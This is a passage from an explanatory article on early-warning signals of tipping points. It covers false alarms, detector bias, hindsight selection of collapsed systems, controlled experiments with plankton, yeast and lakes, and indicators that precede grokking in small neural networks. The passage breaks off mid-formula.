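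Rapidly changing conditions can also cause false alarms. In rate-induced tipping, a system collapses because it cannot keep up with changing conditions, even though a stable state exists throughout. Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping*, simulated this in a simple model of the Atlantic currents. The runs differed only in how fast the same pattern of fresh water was added. Variance rose both in the runs that collapsed and in those that did not. Their own indicator, which also takes the fresh-water input into account, separated the two groups better, but the analyst must know what is driving the system and have measured it.

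### Machine-learning detectors

Neural networks can learn patterns that variance and autocorrelation miss, and Thomas Bury and colleagues published an influential detector based on one in 2021. Such a network trains on hundreds of thousands of simulated series, some leading up to a bifurcation and others from "null" systems whose conditions stay fixed. It then estimates the probability that a new series belongs to each type. *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning* (2023) extended the method to systems that change in discrete steps, where the network outperformed variance and autocorrelation across a range of noise levels and rates of approach to the bifurcation.

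Designers partly choose how often such a detector gives an alarm. In *Early Warning Signals for Bifurcations Embedded in High Dimensions* (2024), null runs make up 25% of the training series. The designers could adjust this share to make positive results more or less common, and they chose a value that gave a reasonable rate on the systems they wanted to test. A low false alarm rate on those systems therefore partly reflects this tuning.

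The more serious weakness is that a network can learn unintended features of its training data. The designers of the 2021 detector trained it on series they had detrended with one particular filter, and using a different filter could cause errors. Two of them, Bauch and Anand, accepted this criticism in 2022 in *Reply to Dablander and Bury*. They explain that the network had learned features of the filter along with features of bifurcations, so it could misclassify a series that plainly has no trend to a human eye. They advise using the same filter for training, testing and application, and training on a greater variety of bifurcations and noise.

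Grohganz and colleagues tested a detector on a type of bifurcation absent from its training. They trained it only on saddle-node bifurcations and null runs. It misclassified about one in seven new series of those two types, with roughly as many misses as false alarms. When they gave it 100 series leading up to transcritical bifurcations, it classified 76% of them as saddle-node bifurcations. They put the misclassification rate at about 47% for the 2021 detector, whose training had included transcritical bifurcations.

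They reduced their own figure to between 32% and 34% by adding a check on whether a series resembles the training data. However, they set the cut-off so that the check was equally accurate for both types, which meant it also rejected about a third of the genuine saddle-node series. In both types, the series that passed tended to be noisier than those that failed, so the check may partly be measuring noise.

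The widest comparison comes from Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*. They tested the trend in variance, detectors published in 2021, 2024 and 2025, and their own new detector, TipPFN, which can also receive example runs from the same system with the distance to the threshold marked at each point. They report areas under the ROC curve instead of false alarm rates. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen run approaching a transition gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen run that is not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

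| System | Variance trend | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | TipPFN, no examples | TipPFN, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple saddle-node system | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Harvested population | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Atlantic currents, bifurcation | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Atlantic currents, rate-induced | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
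| Average of 12 less simple systems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

The last row covers nine simulated systems and three with real data, except for the 2025 detector, where it covers only the nine simulated ones. On average, the three older detectors did little or no better than the variance trend. They could also be badly wrong. The 2021 detector's area of 0.10 means that it gave the higher risk score to the safe run nine times out of ten. It had trained only on bifurcations, and the 2024 detector, built for rate-induced tipping, did much better on the same row.

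The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older detectors. They are designed for at least 500 observations, but Sevinchan and colleagues gave them stretched or padded versions of windows with 128 or fewer. When the team gave each method windows of its intended length, TipPFN still led on six of eight systems. In the simulated systems, TipPFN also received extra variables that carried information about the changing conditions. Several of the researchers work for a company that develops such methods.

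TipPFN's lead depends heavily on the examples. Its average area was 0.81 with two examples and 0.61 with none. Examples are easy to get when the same system can be run many times, but impossible to get when the system has only one history.

### Where simulated warnings do well

Early-warning signals work well in some simulations. In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) used a system with two stable states, one of which vanishes when a parameter λ passes 2. In each run, λ rose smoothly from 0 to either 1, where the system does not tip, or 3, where it does. They used the fluctuations to estimate the recovery rate and extended its trend into the future. The resulting forecasts could distinguish the two kinds of run well.

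They list four requirements for such skill. Conditions must change much more slowly than the system responds, and the noise must be weak enough to separate from the system's own dynamics. The analyst must be able to estimate stability and the uncertainty in that estimate, and must know how far ahead the trend will hold. A trend that closely fits past data may not continue. For example, if conditions move toward the threshold and then turn back, the loss of stability is real but the forecast transition never happens.

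The critics and defenders mostly agree about the simulations but disagree about how many real systems resemble the favourable ones. *From trends to optimized forecasts*, a review by researchers who want to build such warning systems, acknowledges that it is often unclear how to check whether a given system meets the requirements. It also argues that every warning should come with a deadline, as the forecasts of Ashwin and colleagues do. Without a deadline, an alarm can never be shown to be false, because the transition might still be coming.

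## What happens when only systems known to have collapsed are studied

Programmers can simulate as many stable systems as they need to count false alarms, but historical records seldom come with such a comparison group. Researchers usually pick a lake, a fishery or an ice core because it contains a sudden change, then search the earlier data for warning signs. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings argue that choosing cases this way can make a signal look successful when it has detected nothing. Boettiger recalls in the 2012 notebook entry *prosecutors fallacy* that the idea grew out of a remark about the ancient climate shifts that Dakos and others had used as test cases in 2008.

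### The wrong conditional probability

In People v. Collins, the California trial with which the 2012 paper opens, the figure of one in 12 million was for P(E | I), the probability that an innocent person would match the evidence. The jury needed P(I | E), the probability that a person who matches the evidence is innocent. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(I | E) = P(E | I) × P(I) / P(E)

P(I), the chance that a person picked at random is innocent, is almost 1. P(E), the chance that a person picked at random matches the description, is tiny, and dividing by a tiny number can produce a large one. Suppose 12 million people could have committed the crime. On average, one innocent person among them would match the description, in addition to the culprit. If the police arrest somebody only because of the match, the chance that they have the wrong person is about 37%.

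A stable system whose underlying conditions are not changing can still jump to another state because of random fluctuations. This is called a chance transition. It is very unlikely in any one system, but a researcher who searches many records for sudden shifts will collect these rare cases, so a jump alone does not show that a system had been deteriorating. If 10 of 1,000 lakes are deteriorating and certain to collapse, and each of the other 990 has a 1% chance of collapsing anyway, about 20 lakes will collapse, and about half of those will have been stable.

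That problem alone would make early-warning signals look worse than they are, because a researcher who assumed all 20 lakes were deteriorating would count the absence of a signal in the stable ones as a failure. More surprisingly, the paper claims that stable systems that collapse by chance show the signals more often than other stable systems do.

### 266 collapses with nothing deteriorating

To test this, Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population in which individuals are born and die at random. When there are n individuals, the average numbers of births and deaths per unit of time are

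births = 500n² / (n² + 200²)

deaths = 0.5n + 180

The 180 stands for an extra source of mortality, such as a harvest. Births exceed deaths when n is between about 250 and 504, so a population above 250 tends to return to about 504, while one that falls below 250 tends to die out. Ecologists call this an Allee threshold, and it arises when individuals do worse because their population is sparse. Increasing this mortality enough would push the population through a bifurcation, but Boettiger and Hastings kept every parameter constant, so any collapse was due to chance.

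They kept the 266 runs that collapsed and cut each one off just before the collapse, while the population was still above the threshold. Over the 500 observations before the cut, they calculated variance and autocorrelation in a moving window of 250 observations and measured the trend in each with Kendall's tau. They did the same for a random sample of runs not selected for collapse. For both indicators, tau tended to be higher in the collapsed runs than in the random sample. The same bias appeared in a second model, in which a population grows logistically and loses members to a predator, and both alternative states are above zero.

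The preprint gives two totals for the number of runs, 20,000 and 1,000, so the 266 collapses could be 1.3% or 27% of runs. The larger total is more likely. The code for a follow-up, *Prosecutor Fallacy As Large Deviations* (Boettiger, 2013), uses 20,000 runs of 5,000 time units each, and a standard approximation for this kind of escape gives a 1.5% chance of collapse in that time. The same approximation gives about 14% for the 50,000-unit runs described in the preprint, which matches neither percentage.

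The paper graphs the upward shift in tau but does not give a false alarm rate for the collapsed runs. Suppose, for illustration, that only 5% of all stable systems reach a certain tau, but 40% of those about to collapse by chance do. A researcher who collects 20 historical collapses, all due to chance, would expect one of them to reach that tau if the signal were worthless, but would find about eight. This would look like strong evidence for the signal, even though none of the systems had been deteriorating.

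Surrogates, the artificial series used to correct the usual test for tau, do not remove this bias. They show how often a stable system reaches a given tau, but the historical cases are stable systems that also jumped. A fair comparison would use only simulated stable systems that also jumped. Simulating them requires a model of the threshold and the noise, which is rarely available for a real lake or climate.

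### Why a chance collapse resembles slowing down

A population that drifts below 504 is more likely to move back up than to fall further, and this upward pull grows stronger over the first part of the decline. A slow fall gives the pull time to bring the population back, so the runs that reach the threshold are mostly those that get there quickly, through a string of steps in the same direction. Neighbouring observations on the way down are alike, which raises the autocorrelation, and the population moves unusually far from its average, which raises the variance. Both rise even though the population still recovers from small disturbances as fast as ever.

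*No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2013) uses two classical results about large deviations, which are rare and unusually large excursions from a stable state. The average wait for an excursion grows exponentially with the square of its size, but the duration of the final journey outwards grows only with the logarithm of its size. For an excursion of eight standard deviations instead of four, the wait is more than ten billion times longer, while the journey takes only about 0.7 recovery times longer, where a recovery time is one divided by the recovery rate. On average, the journey outwards looks like a recovery in reverse.

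They cite an experiment by Drake and Griffen that found this pattern in local population extinctions, so it is not limited to simulations. They also cite an argument by the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande that the long stasis followed by rapid change in the fossil record could come entirely from small steps.

Because the system moves toward collapse so quickly, the bias appears only if the observations are close enough together. It did not appear in the first simulation, described in *prosecutor's fallacy initial look* (Boettiger, 2012). In that simulation, 129 of 1,000 runs collapsed, and the tau values for variance looked the same in the runs that collapsed and the runs that survived, because the collapse was happening between one observation and the next. Four days later, *finer sampling in prosecutor's fallacy* (Boettiger, 2012) reported clear signs of the bias, strongest for variance,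 in simulations with ten observations per unit of time.

The length of the record matters too. With the birth and death rates above, a collapsing population takes roughly 11 units of time to fall most of the way to the threshold, or 110 observations at ten per unit. If the record has 500 observations and the window is half as long as the record, the fall affects about 44% of the window positions. Tau then averages about 0.7 if the indicator climbs steadily in those windows and has no trend before them. In a record of 5,000 observations with the same spacing and a half-length window, the fall affects only about 4% of the positions, and tau would average below 0.1. Boettiger and Hastings acknowledge that an excursion much shorter than the window may leave the trend almost unchanged. Hindsight selection is therefore a serious objection to a success based on a short record, but a weaker one if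 the indicator had been rising over many recovery times.

### Whether the alarm was right after all

All 266 populations collapsed, but whether an alarm before each collapse would have been correct depends on the cause.

Boettiger and Hastings reply that a forecast has to be judged at the moment somebody makes it. These populations were unlikely to collapse at that point, because the pull back towards the stable state was still strong. By a rough calculation from the rates in their model, a population that has fallen to 377, halfway to the threshold, has about a 0.2% chance of reaching the threshold before it returns to 504. If a manager raised the alarm every time a population fell that far, there would be almost 600 false alarms for each correct one. Selecting only the collapsed runs afterwards removes the false alarms from the data.

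The alarm would also mislead the manager about the cause, by suggesting that conditions were getting worse when they were not.

### Cutting the record earlier, or fitting a model

The bias comes from the last part of the record, when the population is already falling. Boettiger and Hastings accept that ending the record when the population was last at its stable level would remove the bias, but they doubt that anyone could do this in practice, because the stable level of a real system is unknown. If conditions really are deteriorating, that level also moves towards the threshold, so past observations are a poor guide to it. Cutting the record earlier could also remove part of a genuine signal. An analyst making a live forecast has no reason to discard the latest observations, so a test that discards them does not measure how well the forecast would perform.

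This defence is strong for live forecasting, but a historical study could still report its results with and without the last few recovery times before the transition. If the trend disappears without them, a chance transition is a plausible explanation, but if the trend remains, the excursion that carried the system out of its original state cannot have produced it. The check is imperfect because true slowing is also steepest near the threshold, so a weak but real trend might disappear too.

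A more specific method may avoid the problem. Boettiger and Hastings fitted their model of a deteriorating system to each of the 266 collapsed runs. The model's parameter m is zero if the system is stable, and none of the estimates of m differed from zero. Any rise in variance or autocorrelation increases tau, but m is non-zero only if the changes fit the equations for a saddle-node bifurcation.

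They warn that this does not prove the model-based method is immune. All 266 runs came from a stable system, so a method that never raised an alarm would have done equally well. The model-based method can raise alarms, though, since it detected many of the approaching transitions in their earlier simulations.

### Whether chance transitions can be forecast

In *Early warning signals of stochastic switching* (2013), the ecologist John Drake drew a more hopeful conclusion from the 266 collapses. He argued that if variance and autocorrelation tend to rise before a chance transition, they might help predict it, which researchers had thought impossible. Boettiger and Hastings responded the same year in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*.

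Their response was to repeat the analysis on a system that cannot have a transition. They used the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which random shocks push the system away from a single stable state and it always tends to return:

dX = −αX dt + σ dB

α and σ are again the recovery rate and the strength of the noise, and dB is a random shock. With α = 5 and σ = 3.5, the system has a standard deviation of about 1.1. Boettiger and Hastings selected runs that fell to −4, about 3.6 standard deviations below the stable state, and analysed the 1,500 observations before that point. They repeated the test on the population model, selecting runs that fell to 250 or below. In both models, tau was shifted towards positive values. They conclude that any large excursion produces the pattern, whether or not there is another state to fall into.

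The 1,500 observations in the single-state test cover less than four recovery times, so the excursion takes up much of the stretch. This makes the bias easier to produce, but the test still shows that the pattern can occur without a second stable state.

Drake's argument still has some merit if the analyst already knows that a threshold exists. In the population model, the 0.2% chance of collapse at 377 is roughly 50 times the chance in a randomly chosen period of ten units of time. But a manager could learn this from the population count alone, without calculating variance or autocorrelation. The warning would also be very short, because a population that does collapse takes only about two more recovery times to do so. Boettiger and Hastings point out that a response would have to be equally fast, although two recovery times could be long enough to act in a slow system.

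*Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* describes another simulation, in which a system far from its bifurcation jumps between two states under strong but constant noise. There were no consistent warning signals before the jumps, though moderate or weak ones sometimes appeared. The study distinguishes this from a system in which the noise gradually gets stronger. In that system, variance rises along with the risk of a jump, even though recovery is not slowing down. Rising variance is then a useful warning, but the jump is no longer a chance transition in the sense used here, because conditions have changed.

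### Unpublished failures and choices made after the outcome

Hindsight selection would remain even if journals published every result and every analyst fixed the method in advance. Publication bias and after-the-fact analysis are separate problems that can produce apparent successes even in records with no transition.

Publication bias distorts the literature when researchers or journals favour positive results. Suppose that 100 teams test a worthless signal with a 5% false alarm rate. About five will get a positive result by chance. If all five publish, but only a tenth of the other 95 do, about a third of the published studies will report a success. Jäger and Füllsack suspect a similar bias in research on early warning. Some negative results do get published, including *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic* and *No evidence of critical slowing down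 in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers*, but these examples don't show how many others stayed unpublished.

Selection can also happen earlier, when researchers decide which systems to study. In a 2013 review, Boettiger and colleagues found that successful early warnings came from a core of similar examples, in which an abrupt shift, critical slowing down and a bifurcation occurred together. A high success rate among these examples is weak evidence that the warnings would work in a system whose mechanism is unknown.

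An analyst who knows when a lake collapsed can try several indicators, window lengths, smoothing methods and start dates, and keep the combination that gives the clearest warning. This can happen without dishonesty, because each choice can seem reasonable once the result is known. The same problem arises when choosing a start date in tests for a change in the pace of AI progress.

The epidemic experiment allowed 27 possible tests, because the researchers calculated nine statistics, from the mean to the variance of successive differences, and tried three window lengths on the experimental data. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 75%. Tests on the same data overlap, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5% for anyone who reports only the best result. The researchers had a reason for their main window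 of 15 days that did not depend on the outcome, since they raised the temperature every 15 days. They also reported the other windows. Using 30-day windows left only ten observations in which to look for a trend. The statistics then often fell over time, contrary to expectation, which the researchers took as a sign that the 30-day results might be unreliable.

*Practical guide to using Kendall's τ in the context of forecasting critical transitions* uses simulations of a harvested population to show that the settings of the analysis change the distribution of tau, both in systems approaching a transition and in systems that are not. An alarm level that suits one group of settings may therefore be wrong for another. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, tested whether signals are stronger when conditions change quickly or slowly, and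 got opposite answers depending on whether they fixed the length of the record or let it vary.

Analysts could avoid much of this by choosing their methods before seeing the outcome, but the right choice may depend on facts they do not yet have. According to Boerlijst and colleagues, predicting a collapse correctly requires detailed knowledge of the approaching bifurcation, which researchers often gain only after the collapse. The honeycreeper study describes the same difficulty for managers, who have to decide about a species whose fate is unknown, whereas researchers working with simulations or laboratory populations assess the signals after the event.

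## Experiments with replicates and controls, from water fleas to neural networks

An experimenter can avoid hindsight selection by choosing the systems before anything happens to them. The experimenter then steadily worsens conditions for some, keeps conditions constant for the others, and includes every system in the results, whether or not it collapses. If Boettiger and Hastings's 266 collapsed populations had been laboratory cultures, the data would also have included the cultures that survived under the same conditions, making it obvious that the collapses were due to chance.

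The untreated systems, or controls, also show the effects of changes other than the treatment. A drifting thermostat or a new batch of food affects both groups, so it can raise the variance in both without creating a difference between them. Replicates also avoid the conflict over stationarity, because an analyst with 50 identical cultures can measure the variance across them on a single day.

A small control group still gives only a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. If n controls produce no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), using the usual 95% limit. That is 26% for 10 controls and 9.5% for 30, and getting below 5% takes 59 controls with no false alarms. An experiment also can't be used to estimate the base rate, since the experimenter decides how many cultures deteriorate. The experimenter can still choose whichever indicator performed best after seeing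 the results.

### Laboratory populations

The ecologist John Drake said most earlier claims of critical slowing down were "after-the-fact explanations of anomalous observations without clear controls". He made the comment in *Study may help predict extinction tipping point for species*, a University of Georgia news release about an experiment that he and Blaine Griffen published in *Nature* in 2010. They gave some populations of the water flea *Daphnia magna* less and less food and kept others in constant conditions. The control populations survived, but the underfed ones passed their threshold after about 300 days, and the last of them died out on day 416.

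Four indicators showed the threshold approaching as early as 110 days beforehand, or about eight water-flea generations, and the controls did not show the same patterns, according to the summary published with Drake and Griffen's data (2015, *Data from: Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*). When Drake and Griffen used only the underfed populations, without the controls, fluctuations from before the food began to decline obscured the signals. Somebody monitoring a single fishery has no such controls to compare against. Boettiger and Hastings reanalysed one culture with 16 counts and found that rising variance did no better than a random alarm, which suggests that much of the experiment's success depended on comparing groups.

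The water fleas were also approaching a transcritical bifurcation, at which a population shrinks smoothly to zero, so the experiment did not test warnings of an abrupt, hard-to-reverse shift. It is still good evidence that slowing occurs in living populations.

Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, filled that gap with experiments on yeast. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside their walls, which also feeds their neighbours, so a sparse population grows poorly. Every day the researchers moved a small fraction of each population into fresh sugar solution and discarded the rest. At a dilution factor of 750 they kept one cell in 750, so raising the factor has the same effect as raising the death rate.

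They started cultures at many different densities and watched which survived. At each intermediate dilution factor, populations that started above a critical density settled at a stable level, and those that started below it died out. As the factor rose, the stable and critical densities moved closer together, as expected before a saddle-node bifurcation. The experiment's main strength is that the researchers measured the threshold directly instead of inferring it from a model or a collapse. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, a later study of the same kind of system, found that populations were stable at a dilution factor of 1,400 and went extinct at 1,600, and estimated the threshold at about 1,505.

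The yeast also lost resilience as the dilution factor rose. When Dai and colleagues added salt for one day, populations at low dilution factors recovered, but previously stable populations at higher factors went extinct.

To look for warning signals, the team followed at least 46 replicate populations at each dilution factor for five days. The standard deviation began to rise at a dilution factor of about 1,000, two thirds of the way to the threshold, and eventually more than doubled. The autocorrelation time, which measures how long a fluctuation lasts, began to rise at about 1,200 and went from less than two days to more than a week. This is equivalent to the lag-1 autocorrelation between successive days rising from below 0.61 to above 0.87. Skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that some theorists had proposed as a warning signal, showed no systematic change.

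Measuring 46 yeast populations for five days gives 184 pairs of successive days at each dilution factor, compared with four pairs for a single population. The signals were clear largely because the researchers had so many populations. The estimates in the section on sample size suggest that a single culture would have needed months of daily measurements. The signals were also "early" only in the sense that they appeared at conditions some distance from the threshold. Each group stayed at one dilution factor, so nobody had to raise an alarm before a deadline.

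In *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012) pushed cyanobacteria towards collapse with increasingly strong light and gave them small disturbances along the way. Recovery slowed over a wide range of light levels and autocorrelation rose. The team, which included Dakos and Scheffer, nevertheless concluded that randomness makes it impossible to predict when the collapse will come, and proposed using the indicators to rank systems from resilient to fragile. In a follow-up experiment, *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population*, the cyanobacteria adapted to the strong light and avoided the predicted extinction, so a threshold measured earlier in the experiment would have given the wrong forecast.

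Few of these experiments report both a detection rate and a false alarm rate. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* comes closer, with a score that subtracts the share of false positives from the share of true positives, so a random alarm scores zero. The researchers studied *Didinium*, a single-celled predator, and reduced its prey at three different speeds. The best indicators, which combined population counts with body size, scored about 0.7 when the prey declined slowly and about 0.6 when it declined fast. A score of 0.7 could mean 80% detection with 10% false alarms. These indicators were the best of many, so they would probably score lower in a new experiment.

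### One lake and its neighbour

Whole ecosystems are harder to replicate. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with one lake whose food web the team changed and a nearby lake they left alone. The first lake contained mostly small fish and only 39 adult largemouth bass, a predator. The team added 12 bass in July 2008 and 30 more in two batches in June and July 2009. The bass bred, producing about 1,300 young by late August 2009, and the small fish declined. By mid-August 2010 the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of plankton.

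Floating sensors measured chlorophyll, which tracks the amount of algae, every five minutes. The researchers used daily values in 28-day windows to calculate variance, skewness and the rate of return after small disturbances. The return rate in the manipulated lake was close to zero in July 2009, about 13 months before the two food webs converged. Variance was high for most of that summer and into 2010. The reference lake had the same weather and showed no sign of an outside shock.

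But the 13 months run to the end of the transition. By early July 2009 the team had already added 27 of the 42 bass and the food web was reorganising, so the signals show that a shift was under way. We don't know whether stopping the additions then would have saved the original food web, because the experiment was not designed to test that.

The reference lake controls well for weather but less well for everything else, because bass already dominated it. It could not show how often a lake full of small fish produces such signals when nobody adds predators. Chlorophyll had been slightly less variable in the manipulated lake than in the reference lake during the three years before the experiment. This is some evidence against a false alarm, but one control lake without a signal is compatible with almost any false alarm rate. Carpenter and colleagues say they designed the experiment to maximise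 the chance of detecting a signal, by changing the lake slowly and sampling it often.

### Grokking, an abrupt change that researchers can repeat

Researchers can repeat an experiment far more times with neural networks than with lakes. They can restart training with different random numbers (a new seed), and a complete run takes about five minutes on one graphics processor for a very small network. Such networks sometimes show grokking, in which a network first fits its training data and then, much later, suddenly starts to get unseen examples right as well.

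The standard task is addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock. With 97 numbers, 60 + 50 gives 13, because 110 is 13 more than 97. There are 9,409 possible pairs, and the network might train on a fifth of them. It appears to memorise those pairs before it finds the general rule. In a typical experiment, it answers every training pair correctly within about 500 steps, while its answers to the other pairs remain close to guesswork. Then, after roughly 14,000 steps, its accuracy on the other pairs rises sharply to nearly 100%.

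In this system, which anyone can rerun, an ability appears abruptly at a precise time. Several studies in 2026 looked for something that changes beforehand.

### Spectral entropy

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, proposed the most detailed indicator. Just before its output, their network represents each example as a list of 128 numbers. The researchers feed in 512 examples, split the variation among the resulting lists into 128 independent directions, and work out each direction's share p of the total. The normalised entropy is

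H = −(sum of p × ln p over all directions) / ln 128

H is 1 when the variation is spread evenly over all directions and 0 when it lies in a single one. During training, H fell from about 0.78 to about 0.61, which suggests that the network was reorganising around a few useful directions while its accuracy on unseen pairs still looked flat.

The alarm goes off when the measured value falls by more than 0.05 over five consecutive measurements, or about 1,000 steps. In all ten runs it went off before the network generalised. The average lead was 1,020 steps, about 7% of the 14,360 steps the network took on average to generalise.

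They also propose a threshold of 0.609 and state that H fell below it before generalisation in every run. This does not fit their own figures. The threshold is the average H at the moment of generalisation in the same ten runs, and the individual values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Since H was falling steadily, a network that generalised at 0.654 cannot have fallen below 0.609 first.

Truong and colleagues also give a more ambitious formula, which puts the time remaining at about 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65 steps, where H is the entropy. When H is 0.1 above the threshold, the formula gives about 5,500 steps. They tested it by fitting it to nine runs and forecasting the tenth, which is a fairer test than fitting all ten. On average, the error first dropped below 20% about 12,000 steps before generalisation. But someone watching a live run could not know this, because the error depends on when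 the run will generalise. A forecaster who ignored entropy and always predicted step 14,360 would also be within 20%, from the start, for any run that generalised between about 12,000 and 18,000 steps. Truong and colleagues compared entropy with six other predictors, including the size of the weights, but not with the number of steps already taken. Their 95% range for a single forecast is about 6,000 steps either way.

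They describe the formula as consistent with critical slowing down. But the formula implies that H falls faster as generalisation approaches, about two and a half times as fast with 1,000 steps to go as with 10,000. The theory of slowing is also about how fast a system recovers after a disturbance, which is a different quantity from how fast H falls.

The best check on the alarm rule came from a different task, in which networks learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. The rule gave an early alarm in only five of ten runs. Truong and colleagues attribute the misses to the short training time, since these networks generalised after about 4,400 steps on average and the rule needs a 1,000-step window. That may be right, but in live use the rule would still have missed half the transitions.

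### Runs that never generalise

All ten of the original networks generalised, so they could not reveal false alarms. Truong and colleagues did find false alarms in multilayer perceptrons, a simpler type of network, where entropy collapsed but generalisation did not follow. They conclude that the collapse is necessary for generalisation but not sufficient. In another experiment, they blended each example's representation with a little of another's, which delayed generalisation. Two of 30 networks trained this way, with the size of their weights also controlled, did not generalise within 50,000 steps, and in those two H never crossed the threshold. This is encouraging, but two runs are too few to establish a false alarm rate.

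The label "never" is also doubtful. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) studied the weight norm, a single number that measures the overall size of a network's weights. In ordinary training, their networks generalised when the norm had fallen to a particular value. That value varied by only 1–2% when they changed the amount of training data, so it looked like an excellent threshold. But when they held the norm fixed at various levels throughout training, the networks still generalised, though at different times. The time needed grew as e^(7.5ρ), where ρ is the norm divided by its usual value at generalisation.

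By this formula, a network that needed 20,000 steps at ρ = 1 would need about 62,000 at ρ = 1.15. An experimenter who stopped the ρ = 1.15 run at 50,000 steps would record that the network never generalised and count any alarm as false. Negative controls in this field therefore need a stated time limit.

The intervention also shows why a consistent reading before each transition is weak evidence of what caused it. The norm was almost the same every time because training normally lowers it at a certain pace. Its usual value changed with the number of possible sums and the strength of weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights. A threshold learned under one set of conditions would therefore have been wrong under another.

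### Avalanches, and a test for a true phase transition

*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026) used gradients, which determine how training adjusts each weight. The method places them on an artificial network, lets the largest ones spill over to their neighbours, and counts the spills that follow, as in a simple earthquake model. The size of the largest such chain of spills, or avalanche, grows as N^D, where N is the number of weights. For unrelated random gradients, D is about 1. In the addition task, it was about 1.12 before generalisation and 0.92 afterwards.

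D is a slope across models of different sizes, so it cannot be calculated for a single run. Wang calculated it by aligning the runs at the point in training when each generalised, which a forecaster would not know in advance. D did not visibly cross 1 without this alignment. Wang also reports that D diverged between runs that generalised and runs that did not 100 to 200 epochs before the change (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Some networks generalised as early as epoch 29, so this lead time cannot apply to all of them. The two groups also contained different mixtures of model sizes, which complicates the comparison because D depends on size.

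In a companion study, *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Wang (2026) trained smaller networks on XOR, a logical rule with only four possible inputs. The networks train on all four, so there are no unseen examples and the abrupt change is not grokking in the usual sense. D rose from 0.90 to 1.20, crossing 1 at the change itself, whereas it had fallen in the addition runs. The rule "raise the alarm when D rises through 1", taken from the XOR runs, would therefore have been wrong for addition.

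Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, tested whether grokking is literally a phase transition. In physics, a phase transition gets sharper as the system gets larger, while a merely steep change eventually stops sharpening. They took the number of possible sums as the system's size, trained networks on different fractions of the pairs, and measured how strongly the final representations were concentrated in five directions. The change became sharper with size and kept occurring near 40% of the pairs. The variation between seeds at the boundary also kept growing with size, and a phase transition fitted this growth much better than a curve that levels off.

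Bi and colleagues tested only one simple levelling-off curve, and their evidence comes from 13 sizes in the main experiment and six in the follow-up. They could not determine whether the transition is continuous or first-order. The distinction matters for warnings because a first-order transition, like the freezing of supercooled water, can begin with a random fluctuation while the old state is still stable. Their boundary lies between networks trained on different amounts of data, and no single network crosses it during training, so the result provides no evidence about advance warning within a run.

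| Study and measure | Networks trained | Lead time | Rule fixed before the test? | Runs that did not generalise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues, entropy, addition | 10 | 1,020 steps on average | No, threshold taken from the same runs | None in the main test |
| Truong and colleagues, entropy, rearrangements | 10 | Early alarm in 5 of 10 | Same alarm rule as for addition | None |
| Truong, Doan and colleagues, weight norm | 12–16 seeds | Not measured | No, usual norm measured first | Only as runs stopped too soon |
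| Wang, avalanches, addition | Six sizes in the main analysis | 100–200 epochs between groups | No, runs aligned on the known date | Yes |
| Wang, avalanches, XOR | 48 | None | No, runs split at the known date | None in the main analysis |
| Bi and colleagues, concentration, addition | 6,500, then 3,300 | Not measured | Yes, for the follow-up | Yes, by varying the data |

### Grokking as a chance transition

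If a network groks because its old state gradually loses stability, variance and autocorrelation might rise beforehand. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a mechanism in which neither has to rise. The network starts in a metastable state, which is like a valley that is stable against small disturbances but is not the deepest one. Training picks examples at random, which disturbs the network, and eventually a series of these disturbances carries it out of the valley.

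They worked with linear networks of only 170 weights, for which the valleys can be calculated. For each feature of the data, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

loss = ½(λ − η)² + ½βλ^(2/L)

Here η is the true strength of the feature, λ is the strength the network has learned, L is the number of layers, and β sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. With three layers, the penalty contains λ^(2/3), which rises infinitely steeply from zero. Learning a tiny amount of the feature therefore raises the penalty more than it reduces the error, so λ = 0 remains a local minimum of the loss for any positive β. If β is small enough, there is a second, deeper minimum where the network has learned the feature.

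Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately trapped networks in the shallower valley by starting them in a state where they had learned only one of the two features of their data. A network started this way stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then escaped abruptly, while a network with a random start learned both features in about 10 epochs. With only 25 training examples, they also reproduced the pattern of grokking, in which the error on unseen data stays high for a long time and then drops.

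The average wait τ followed the law that chemists use for reactions that need heat to get started:

ln τ = ln τ₀ + E/T

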